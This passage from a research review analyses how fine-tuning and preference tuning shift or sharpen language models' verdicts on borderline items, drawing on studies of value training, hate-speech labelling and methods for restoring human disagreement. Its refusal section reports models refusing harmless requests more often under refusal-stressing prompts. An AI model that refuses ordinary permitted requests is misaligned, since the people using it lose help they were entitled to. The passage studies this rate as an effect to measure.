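Researchers can separate the two by comparing the models' log-odds on the same items. If *p* is the base model's probability of yes on an item and *q* is the tuned model's, the simplest description of what tuning did is

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*,

with the same *a* and *b* for every item. If *a* is greater than 1, verdicts sharpen. If *b* is not zero, the boundary moves, and a negative *b* makes the concept narrower.

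Suppose the base model gives the ambulance a 0.60 probability of yes, which is log-odds of 0.41. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, the tuned model's log-odds are 1.62 and its probability of yes is 0.835. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, its log-odds are −0.59 and its probability of yes is 0.36, so the answer changes to no. This second pair of values moves the boundary from a base probability of 0.50 to 0.73, where the base log-odds are 1, and every item between those probabilities changes from yes to no.

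| Base model's probability of yes | *a* = 4, *b* = 0 | *a* = 1, *b* = −1 | *a* = 4, *b* = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.835 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | over 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The new line lies at base log-odds of −*b*/*a*, so its position depends on both *a* and *b*. In the last column, *b* is four times as large as in the column before it, but the line is in the same place because *a* is also four times as large. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −1, the line would have moved only to a base probability of 0.56.

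Under the optimal-policy formula for preference tuning, raters who favour one side equally on every item shift the concept's boundary without sharpening it. The boundary sharpens when raters share the base model's leanings, because tuning then strengthens those leanings.

### What a change of temperature can undo

When each answer is a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to *T* divides the log-odds by *T*. If tuning multiplied the log-odds by 4, a temperature of 4 restores the base model's probability of 0.60. But dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign, so no temperature can move a probability across 0.50. If a tuned model gives the ambulance a probability of 0.36, a temperature of 4 raises it only to 0.46. So if tuning both sharpened the verdicts and moved the boundary, rescaling can undo the sharpening but not the shift.

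Researchers can distinguish sharpening from a boundary shift by finding the temperature that brings the tuned model's verdicts closest to the base model's across all items, then examining the differences that remain. If fine-tuning only sharpened the verdicts, no differences remain and every item keeps its leading verdict. If it shifted the boundary, leading verdicts have changed in one direction, starting with the items nearest the boundary. If they have changed in both directions, the tuned model ranks the items differently, and no single *a* and *b* can describe the change. Binz and colleagues used part of this reasoning on Psych-201 when they took lower accuracy as a sign that some leading answers had changed.

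The test uses recorded probabilities. Sampling new text at a higher temperature differs because the model may write a different answer. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked one base model and two tuned models factual questions at seven temperatures to see whether temperature changed only how readily they expressed confidence. Temperature also changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The base model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0.

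A second complication is that *b* includes any preference for a particular answer word. A tuned model may say "no" more often because it has a narrower concept of a vehicle, or because it now favours the word "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which measures how readily models take actions, separates the two by swapping the meanings of the answers. For the ambulance, researchers could ask both whether it counts as a vehicle and whether it falls outside the category. If tuning moves the log-odds against "vehicle" by 1.4 on the first question and by 0.6 on the second, the average, 1.0, is the shift in the concept's boundary, and half the difference, 0.4, is the preference for "no".

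### Training towards one side of a value choice

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) followed a shift of this kind across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), though they didn't fit this equation. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two defensible answers, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism.

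These are choices between values, not judgements about whether something falls under a concept. The training was also deliberately one-sided. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one end and another towards the opposite end, giving twelve runs per model and method. They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already tuned, so its runs show the effect of further training, not the difference between a base model and its tuned version.

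The training set had 1,417 questions. The researchers held out the other 1,536, including every question about work and family, for three measurements. First, they asked each question without any instruction to find the model's default. Second, they told the model to answer by a principle describing one end of the dimension, then by a principle describing the other, and counted the question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Third, they asked the model which of the two answers expressed each principle, and counted the question as recognised only if the model was right both times.

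The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 before and after three passes through the supervised training data. The starting default is 50% because each pair of runs trains the model towards opposite answers to the same questions.

| | Before training | After: new questions on trained topics | After: work | After: family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
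| Followed both instructions | 88% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Recognised both answers | 76% | 10% | 12% | 11% |

In one run of each pair, the trained side is the opposite of the model's original verdict, so a default of 100% means that training reversed nearly all of those verdicts, including those on which the starting model had leaned firmly the other way. This is a boundary shift that no temperature could undo. It is far larger than the shift in the ambulance example, which affects only items between 0.50 and 0.73. The default moved just as far on work and family, which were absent from training, so the models had learned to favour a value, not just a set of answers.

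After training, the model usually gave the trained side's answer whichever principle the prompt described. Recognition fell along with steerability, and steering rarely succeeded on questions where recognition failed. This suggests that the model wasn't mainly withholding answers it recognised. On a smaller group of questions, however, it recognised both answers but still didn't follow both instructions.

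The models hadn't entirely lost the opposing view, because they expressed it better when they answered in their own words. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses a given side. Without instructions, the average rating for the trained side rose from 4.00 to 6.09, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. When the prompt asked for the opposite side, the average rating for that side fell from 6.28 to 4.89 after 1,314 training steps, so the answers still leaned slightly the way the prompt asked. At the same checkpoint, only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions were steerable. A multiple-choice test can therefore greatly overstate how much of the opposing view a model has lost.

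A one-sided default doesn't always come with this loss. In the DPO runs, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength of training, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty for leaving the starting model and fell below 25% with the weakest.

In the RLHF runs, weaker penalties produced larger shifts. With a penalty weight of 0.2 (5 in Dierking and colleagues' inverse notation), the final models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions, hardly more than at the start. They did so on 69% with a weight of 0.05, and on between 86% and 96% with weights of 0.02 or less. If a reward model scores the trained side higher by the same amount on every question, the theory gives *a* = 1 and *b* equal to that amount divided by the penalty weight. When all the training labels agreed, the median differences in reward ranged from 0.08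 to 0.50. A difference of 0.3 gives *b* = 1.5 with a weight of 0.2, which a firm initial leaning can outweigh, but *b* = 15 with a weight of 0.02, which hardly any initial leaning can outweigh.

### When a quarter or nearly half of the labels disagree

Real raters rarely all agree, so the researchers repeated the RLHF runs with the preferred answer reversed on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, reversing 25% of the labels did not reduce how often the final models chose the majority's side by default. They did so on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when no labels were reversed. Reversing 45% lowered the figure to 70%.

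The reward models caused this. Although a quarter of their training labels favoured the minority's side, they scored the majority's side higher on more than 90% of the training questions in every run. They had learned which value the labels usually favoured and applied it even where the label favoured the other. With 45% of labels reversed, the reward models were much less consistent. On average across the twelve reward models, the majority's answer scored higher on about two thirds of the held-out questions, which is close to the 70% default of the models trained with them.

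Dierking and colleagues link the weaker effect in the 55/45 runs to small differences in reward, with medians of at most about 0.01. But with a penalty weight of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 still gives *b* = 10. The two percentages match, which suggests that the tuned models favored whichever answer the reward model scored higher on each question, and that the default stopped at 70% mainly because the reward models scored the minority's answer higher on the remaining questions.

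These experiments also represent human disagreement only in a limited way. Each question had a single label, and the questions that got the minority's label were chosen at random, so a reward model had no pattern of disagreement to learn. On real borderline cases, the minority's votes cluster on particular items, so a reward model could learn where people disagree.

Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The multiple-choice scores also compare the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", and training sometimes left little probability on either. The supervised result still holds, since steerability was at most 0.9% in each of the six runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters. The RLHF figures are less reliable, because the average probability on the letters was between 13% and 41%.

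A smaller experiment on American survey questions gave a less dramatic result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 towards the majority positions of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On 374 held-out political questions, the default reached 93% and steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition, the model's ability to tell which answer belonged to which group, was poor before training but rose from 13% to 33%.

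### Which requests a model refuses

Harmful requests are a real category whose boundary developers try to set. Many studies of refusal count verdicts on two groups of clear cases, so they can't estimate *a* and *b* item by item. They can use signal detection theory instead, a method from psychology for separating how well a judge tells two groups apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. If a model refuses a share *H* of harmful requests and a share *F* of harmless ones, its sensitivity and criterion are

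*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily. A pure boundary shift changes *c* but not *d*′. Sharpening changes neither when researchers count only leading verdicts.

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared three small base models with their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. The models always generated the most probable next token, so sharpening alone could not have produced the increase in refusals.

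A boundary shift alone doesn't explain the results either. If *d*′ had stayed the same, a shift large enough to raise refusals of harmful requests from 48% to 90% would have raised refusals of harmless ones from 3% to about 29%. By the formulas above, *c* fell from 0.97 to 0.30 and *d*′ rose from 1.83 to 3.16, so the chat versions refused more readily and also distinguished harmful from harmless requests better. The comparison used requests that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so it provides little evidence about borderline ones, such as a question about poisons from someone writing a crime novel.

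The base models' exact refusal rates are not very reliable. Two of the three base models received a different prompt format from their chat versions, and the researchers identified refusals by stock openings such as "I cannot", which base models may use less often. A reply under the post reports that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt and 100% after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant. That difference is larger than the average difference between the base and chat versions.

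Prompts also move the boundary in tuned models, though less. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 tuned models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The average *c* was 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models had a lower *c* under the refusal prompts. At a *d*′ of 2.4, typical of these models, that change raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from about 4% to 7% for safe ones. The type of prompt had much less effect on *d*′.

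The experiment included no base models, so it can't show what tuning did to the boundary, but it is another reason to compare versions on identical prompts.

### What counts as hateful

The clearest sign of a moved boundary comes from hate speech, though the comparison is between two tuned models. *Using LLMs and Preference Optimization for Agreement-Aware HateWiC Classification* (Loftus, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 8B using about 4,000 example sentences from Wiktionary, each containing a term that three people had judged hateful or not in that context. One version had only supervised training after pretraining, and the other also had RLHF. The supervised version matched the majority label 76% of the time, and the RLHF version 68%. Their F1 scores for hateful terms were 0.755 and 0.517, respectively, on a scale that accounts for both missed cases and false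 alarms and has a maximum of 1.

The published scores also give a rough estimate of how often each model labelled a sentence hateful. The supervised version did so for about half of the sentences, close to the annotators' 47%, and the RLHF version for about a fifth. Sensitivity was similar, with *d*′ around 1.4 for both, while the criterion *c* rose from about −0.1 to about 1. This is close to a pure shift of the boundary towards a narrower concept of hate. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model more conservative about predicting hate speech.

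But the shift didn't appear when the same models estimated how many annotators would find the term hateful, choosing from "all", "most", "half", "few" and "none". The RLHF version chose "all" or "most" slightly more often than the supervised version, for 26% of the sentences compared with 21%. If RLHF had narrowed a single concept that the model used for every question, both answers should have moved the same way. RLHF may instead have made the model less likely to call something hateful in its own verdict. The study didn't include a pretrained base model, so we also can't tell where the boundary lay before supervised training.

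GPT-5-mini, another tuned model, errs in the opposite direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), it relabelled texts that already had hate labels, changing 748 from "non-hate" to "hate" and only 270 from "hate" to "non-hate". Its boundary was therefore wider than that of the original labels, but without a base version to compare, it is unclear whether tuning widened it. Together with the HateWiC result, this is a reason not to assume that safety training always makes models label more text as hate.

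A boundary can also move for some cases within a concept but not for others. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares hate speech classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on a language model's labels. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set. Their share of the false positives was four to five times as large for the classifiers trained on the model's labels, and 2.4 times as large for the classifier trained on human labels. This pattern rests on about 11 test comments and barely affected the overall scores, but it illustrates how fitting one value of *b* to a whole concept can average out a local shift. This study didn't compare base and tuned models either.

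People's disagreement about hate speech is concentrated near a boundary. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a set of posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of the disagreement is between "hateful" and "offensive". A small value of *b* could change many verdicts on such posts without affecting the clear cases. The paper trains classifiers on these labels but doesn't test base and tuned versions of a language model.

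### Changes in how a model ranks the cases

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions, using identical prompts and recording log-odds on every item. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Unlike borderline cases where people disagree, this question has known answers. The tuned models' log-odds were much more spread out. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation was between 0.21 and 0.53 for the base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 for the tuned ones. A value of *a* above 1 would produce a similar increase in spread.

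Laubrock calculated a version of *d*′ from the log-odds, and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across all 18. Sharpening and a boundary shift would both have left the order of the texts, and so this *d*′, unchanged. The tuned models had therefore changed which texts they rated as more likely to come from an AI. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change appeared after supervised training and little of it after preference tuning. Neither rescaling the temperature nor moving the threshold can repair this kind of change.

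Laubrock also tested how little training it takes to redirect such a judgement. Starting from the OLMo 2 base model, he added 1,994 correctly labelled judgements about news articles to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. Compared with training on the conversations alone, adding these judgements improved the model's verdicts on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its verdicts on students' chat messages. The model then rated the human messages as more likely to come from an AI than the AI-written ones.

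## What a tuned model still knows about disagreement, and how it can be restored

A tuned model that answers "yes" to the ambulance question every time may still estimate correctly that 40% of people would say no. If this is common, tuning changes models' answers more than it changes their information about how people disagree, and much of the lost disagreement should be easy to recover.

### Estimating how people would vote

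Ni and colleagues compared two ways of getting tuned models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict how human annotators' labels would be distributed. For a stated estimate, the model gave the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. For a sampled distribution, the researchers asked the model ten times for the most likely human label. Every prompt included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider possible disagreement. Of the five datasets of human labels, one contains posts labelled as hateful or not, one contains preferences between chatbot responses, and three contain posts labelled for whether they express positive, negative or ambiguous emotion.

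The researchers compared stated estimates with sampling in 120 settings, using models of up to 70 billion parameters. Stated estimates had the higher variance correlation in 95.0% of settings and were closer to the human vote on contested items in 98.3%. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label, with stated estimates doing better in only 28.3% of settings.

The wording of the questions partly explains these margins. A model asked for the most likely label should give the majority verdict every time, even if it estimates that 40% of annotators disagree. Its ten identical answers are then correct, but they count as a predicted vote of 100 to 0. A fairer comparison would have asked for the model's own verdict, or for the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. The results are good evidence that asking for a percentage gives a better estimate of the vote, but they don't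 show how much information about disagreement the models' own verdicts leave out. Evidence from opinion surveys also favors asking for percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) asks for stated distributions because Meister and colleagues found them more accurate than both token probabilities and sequences of answers.

The estimates were still far from accurate. With no worked examples in the prompt, the variance correlations, averaged over model sizes, ranged from about 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. A much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human votes reached 0.55 on hate speech, so it is possible to predict that disagreement better than the larger models did.

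The next table gives the average distance between the estimates and the human vote on contested items, again without worked examples.

| Dataset | RLHF models, direct answer | RLHF models, step by step | Reasoning-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
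| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Since at least a third of the annotators held the minority view on each of these items, a model that estimated 50% every time would miss by at most 0.17, which is smaller than every average error in the table. The models must often have estimated a clear majority where the annotators were closely divided. Part of the error may come from how the researchers chose the items. Each had only a handful of annotators, and some three-to-two votes would have become more lopsided with a hundred. A model that accurately estimated the population's views would look too confident on those items.

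Reasoning-trained models came closer to the vote than RLHF models in only 18% of the settings with contested items. Asking RLHF models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of those settings. In the table, however, the reasoning-trained models did better than RLHF models that answered directly on four of the five datasets, where they did worse only than RLHF models that also reasoned. When the prompt included five worked examples, they did worse than both groups of RLHF models on four of the five datasets.

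Ni and colleagues made reasoning-trained models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", but this rarely made a significant difference. They also read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning-trained model, and DeepSeek-V3, its RLHF counterpart, gave different estimates. In 85% of them, R1 concentrated on the guidelines and assumed that all annotators would apply them in the same way, while V3 considered people with different backgrounds. They suggest that training on mathematics and code encourages R1's approach. Their smaller reasoning models are not a clean test of this, because DeepSeek made them by training existing models to imitate R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own.

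Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation narrows the spread of a model's scores, which seems to conflict with the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. The difference probably depends on what the model is asked to give after reasoning. A verdict usually follows the side that the explanation took, whereas a percentage can reflect arguments for both sides. Wang and colleagues also found that a tuned model's less probable answers contain useful information. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging all of a model's possible scores, weighted by probability, was more accurate than taking the most probable score at identifying which of two responses people preferred.

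Ni and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning increases or reduces the information a model has about disagreement. Researchers could compare the base and tuned versions of a model by giving both the same list of items, each with the percentage of people who chose each answer, followed by a new item to complete. This format doesn't rely on the base model to follow a request.

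### Balanced answers and one-sided judgements

A model can say that a question is open to debate instead of estimating a percentage. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five tuned models do so consistently in different roles. Its contested questions came from ten datasets and included moral dilemmas, cultural norms and matters of taste, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends.

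In the first role, the model answered the question itself and could agree, disagree or call it debatable. In the second, another copy of the model wrote a response of up to 100 words for each side, and the model judged the two. It either compared them directly, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10. In the third, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

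In every category of question, all five models were less neutral when comparing two responses than when answering the question themselves. On matters of taste, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 72 to 96 percentage points. Results were mixed when the models scored the responses separately. For example, four of the five became more neutral on questions about the likely explanation for an event, because they gave both responses the same score. Debates usually reduced neutrality too.

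Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the neutrality of the open answers may be a facade. This is plausible for some questions, but a judge that prefers one response isn't necessarily taking a side. The criteria in the prompts included helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so the judge could prefer a response because its argument was better. In debates, the number of ties depended on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were arguing. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. The researchers infer that judges keep their original stance, but a stable number of ties doesn't show that a judge favoured the same side each time.

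The balanced answers are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. The prompt offered "debatable" as an option, and without that option GPT-4o often chose a side. Since every question in the collection was contested, a model could also score perfectly by calling everything debatable, even clear cases such as whether a family car is a vehicle. A good percentage estimate for each item is better evidence because it is harder to produce without knowing where people disagree.

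The one-sided judgements matter for training because developers increasingly use language models as raters. If a model prefers "yes" in every comparison about the ambulance, a reward model trained on its choices will get unanimous data, even if people are evenly divided. Where Radharapu and colleagues had human votes, the model judges with the most consistent verdicts also differed most from those votes.

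### Whether the information survives inside the model

Researchers can look for information that a model doesn't express by reading its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes between receiving a text and producing an output. A *linear probe* combines these numbers into a prediction. To predict the share of people who would say yes to an item, it would compute

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

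where **h** is the list of activations for that item, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers choose **w** and *b* using items with known votes, leave the language model itself unchanged, and test the probe on new items.

Probes can find information that a model's answers don't reveal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama 3 8B. A model can therefore give a false answer even when its earlier layers distinguish true from false. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that probes also matched people's majority preferences about chatbot responses better than the models' own answers did. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label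 Propagation* (2026) finds that pretrained models contain information about preferences before any preference tuning.

These preference probes only predict which side people favour, so a probe could identify every majority correctly without distinguishing a 60/40 vote from a 99/1 vote. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring disagreement by predicting how difficult people find a question. But people can find a question difficult and still agree on the answer, as with a hard arithmetic problem that nobody disputes once they have worked it out.

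A direct test could train two probes to predict how votes split in ChaosNLI, which has a hundred votes per item. One probe would use the activations of a base model, and the other those of its tuned version. If both predicted the split on new items equally well, tuning would have left information about disagreement in place. The probes might also rely on simple features of the text that go with disagreement, such as words like "many" or "probably". Comparing them with a predictor based only on word counts would show how much these features explain. Even if the tuned model retains the information, it might not use it when it answers. To find out, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the model's estimates of the vote changed.

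A failed probe would also be hard to interpret, because the information could be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, for example, probes predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, would answer questions correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network scored 0.76. On a related task, the neural network lost more accuracy than the linear probe, so the information may really have become less accessible there.

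Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, came close to probing for the split itself. They used a fixed OpenAI model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises it, and trained a small neural network to predict the ChaosNLI votes from the embeddings. On new items, the entropy of the predictions correlated with the entropy of the votes at 0.284, so the embeddings contained some information about which items divide people. But the result can't show what tuning does to that information, because the study used only one embedding model.

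Dierking and colleagues provide more direct evidence that tuning can block access to information without erasing it. Their one-sided training had left Llama 3.1 almost unable to recognise which answer expressed the opposing value, or to give that answer on request. They then trained the model further on recognition questions with correct answers for both sides. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions. The model's default answers mostly stayed on the side the original training had favoured.

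Such a fast recovery would be surprising if the model had to learn the opposing values from scratch. But the extra training supplied correct answers, and the recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, so the model may partly have learned how to handle that kind of prompt. The experiment suggests that a model can regain the ability to express a minority view, but it did not test estimates of how many people hold each value, and a model could express a minority view without being able to estimate the size of the minority.

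### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest remedy requires no training and uses whatever information about disagreement the tuned model retains. In *verbalized sampling*, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. A program then picks one answer at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a request for five jokes about coffee. For the ambulance, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the program would return "yes" about six times in ten.

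For a yes-or-no verdict, this amounts to stating an estimate and then drawing an answer at random, so the resulting split can only be as accurate as the estimate. The request also has to specify whether a probability of 0.6 for "yes" means that 60% of people would say yes or that the model is 60% confident that yes is correct. These can differ greatly. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can be entirely confident in the majority label, and correct, on an item where 40% of people disagree.

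Much of the interest in verbalized sampling concerns variety, but the probabilities may add little to it. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking a model to list all the answers it can, without probabilities, on questions that have many answers. With 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities without probabilities and 84% with them in one prompt format, and 68% and 69% in another. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities in the first format and clearly better in the second, 79% against 72%. The prompt format mattered more than the probabilities. Coverage also doesn't measure proportions. When there are only two possible verdicts, a model that lists both has full coverage whether it gives them 60% and 40% or 99% and 1%.

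Since the model doesn't change, it keeps all its ordinary abilities, but its reply is longer and a program has to read it. A random draw is useful to a researcher simulating a crowd, who needs varied verdicts. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to drive an ambulance into a park, because the answer might be different a minute later. That person learns more from the estimate itself and the reasons on each side.

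### Training on people's votes

Other remedies train a model on data that preserve disagreement. *Soft-label training* rewards the model for matching the full distribution of human labels on each item. *Hard-label training* uses only the majority label, which rewards the model for certainty even when people disagree.

Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on ChaosNLI, on texts rated for politeness, and on images that people find hard to classify. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three, reducing the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness and 32% on the images. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but these figures average about 20%. The entropy correlation of 0.284 on ChaosNLI mentioned above came from soft labels, while hard labels gave 0.130. Soft labels also raised accuracy at predicting the majority label from 52% to 55%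 on ChaosNLI, but didn't change it significantly on the other two datasets.

A model's predictions can be close to the votes even if it hasn't learned where people disagree. The small models that Ni and colleagues trained on chatbot preferences had distances of only 0.09 and 0.11 from the votes on contested items. But on a random sample of items, their variance correlations were 0.003 and 0.020. The most likely explanation is that they predicted close to an even split on most items, much like the flat model in the invented example.

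Soft-label training needs new human data, with several votes for every training item. The politeness texts had about seven votes each and the ChaosNLI items had a hundred. This makes annotation more expensive, though accuracy didn't drop in these experiments. Singh and colleagues trained only small classifiers on fixed embeddings, so their results don't show how soft labels would affect a chatbot's other abilities.

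### Spectrum Tuning and Centaur

Sorensen and colleagues developed Spectrum Tuning to train whole language models on varied answers. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many of the tasks record different people's opinions or ratings. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a particular form, or of random draws from a known distribution. The data contain 50,100 sequences, each with a description and a series of inputs and outputs.

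Training works as follows:

1. Each sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by examples in random order. In a survey task, each example has a question as its input and one person's answer as its output.
2. The model predicts the sequence token by token, but the penalty counts only the outputs. The model therefore learns to predict people's answers without also learning to predict the survey questions.
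3. In a fifth of the sequences, the program leaves out the description. It then also ignores the penalty on the first output, since nothing has yet told the model what the task is.
4. The model goes through the data only once, which makes it less likely to memorise particular answers.

When the model predicts the first output, its prompt describes the task but contains no earlier answers, so it does best by matching how people's answers vary. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones. In the Number Game, for instance, it can learn how broadly a particular player interprets the concept.

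Sorensen and colleagues tested Spectrum Tuning on three models, using seven datasets whose sources they had kept out of the training data. The Spectrum-tuned models came closer to the target distributions than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, did worse in 1, and did not differ significantly in the other 10. Their average divergence from the targets was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models. They also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models.

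Some of the largest gains were on random draws from an urn, where Gemma's divergence fell from 0.071 to 0.021 and Llama's from 0.124 to 0.032. On the Number Game, the dataset closest to borderline cases, Spectrum Tuning did not consistently improve predictions of how a group would divide over a new number. Divergence hardly changed for Gemma (0.049 to 0.051), rose for Qwen (0.043 to 0.052) and fell for Llama (0.060 to 0.055). Spectrum Tuning did make all three models better at learning a single player's concept from that player's earlier answers. Their penalties were between 0.62 and 0.64, whereas none of the base versions had scored below 0.693, the penalty for a coin toss.

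Spectrum Tuning repaired the distributions of models that had already been through ordinary tuning. The main experiments could not test this because they started from base models. In another experiment, the researchers started from the ordinary tuned versions, and Spectrum Tuning reduced their average divergence from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when it started from the base models.

This doesn't prove that the information had survived. The repair used 38,800 training sequences, many of them full of human answers, so the models could have relearned how people's answers tend to vary. The content of the data seems to matter. With only 3,900 training sequences, varied data gave an average divergence of 0.086, close to the base models' 0.083, while data from tasks that test knowledge and ability gave 0.111. The test questions came from other sources, so the models can't simply have memorised the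 human votes on them.

The main drawback of Spectrum Tuning is that it produces less useful assistants. On standard tests of ability, the models performed about as well as their base versions and generally worse than the ordinary tuned ones. They also learned to continue a described task rather than to chat. In one part of a human evaluation, they often ignored specific requirements such as answering in five words. Spectrum Tuning is therefore better suited to simulating a group of people than to replacing a chatbot, though the researchers suggest that developers could combine the two kinds of model.

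*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that specialises further in predicting people. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the model is Llama 3.1 70B trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. As in Spectrum Tuning, the penalty counts only selected tokens, here the participants' responses. When Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data, its average gain was 0.28 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true gain is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5 and unlikely to be zero.

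Centaur's extra training clearly adds human data, since it consists of people's recorded choices. The model's success on new experiments shows that it learned something general from these choices about how people respond. Like the other scores on this kind of data, Centaur's doesn't measure how well the model predicts a split vote on one item. It also doesn't measure how useful the model is as an assistant.

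### Setting a target for the mix of views

Developers who want to keep preference tuning can instead control how often the model expresses each view. Dierking and colleagues call their method *stance-distribution matching*. It adds a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective, for departing from a mix of views that the developer has chosen. In their theoretical analysis, the best policy gives each view a share proportional to

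(its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the strength of the second penalty.

Suppose ordinary preference tuning would make the model answer yes about the ambulance 98.9% of the time, and the developer sets a target of 60%. The model would still answer yes 92% of the time with α = 0.5 and 69% of the time with α = 0.9. It would reach the target only at α = 1. The penalty changes how often each view appears. Among the responses that say yes, the model keeps the same preference for clear and helpful ones that it learned from raters.

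In practice, the program follows these steps:

1. The developer chooses a dimension of disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and specifies how often responses should fall at each point between its two ends.
2. A language model identifies the prompts that involve this dimension.
3. The model in training writes several responses to each of these prompts, and another language model rates where each response falls on the scale.
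4. The program pools the ratings from all the prompts, compares them with the target, and updates the model to increase its reward while reducing the difference.

Pooling requires far fewer samples, but the target then applies to the whole collection of prompts. A model could meet a 60/40 target by firmly answering yes to 60% of the questions and no to the other 40%. Dierking and colleagues regard a target for the whole collection as more natural because it doesn't require a model to change its stance when someone repeats a request. That is reasonable for an assistant, but a model with a fixed answer to each question wouldn't reproduce the human split on any single borderline case.

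So far, the researchers have tested the method only in two preliminary settings, using a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through supervised training. In each, they rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target mix for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first dimension and closer to the target on the second.

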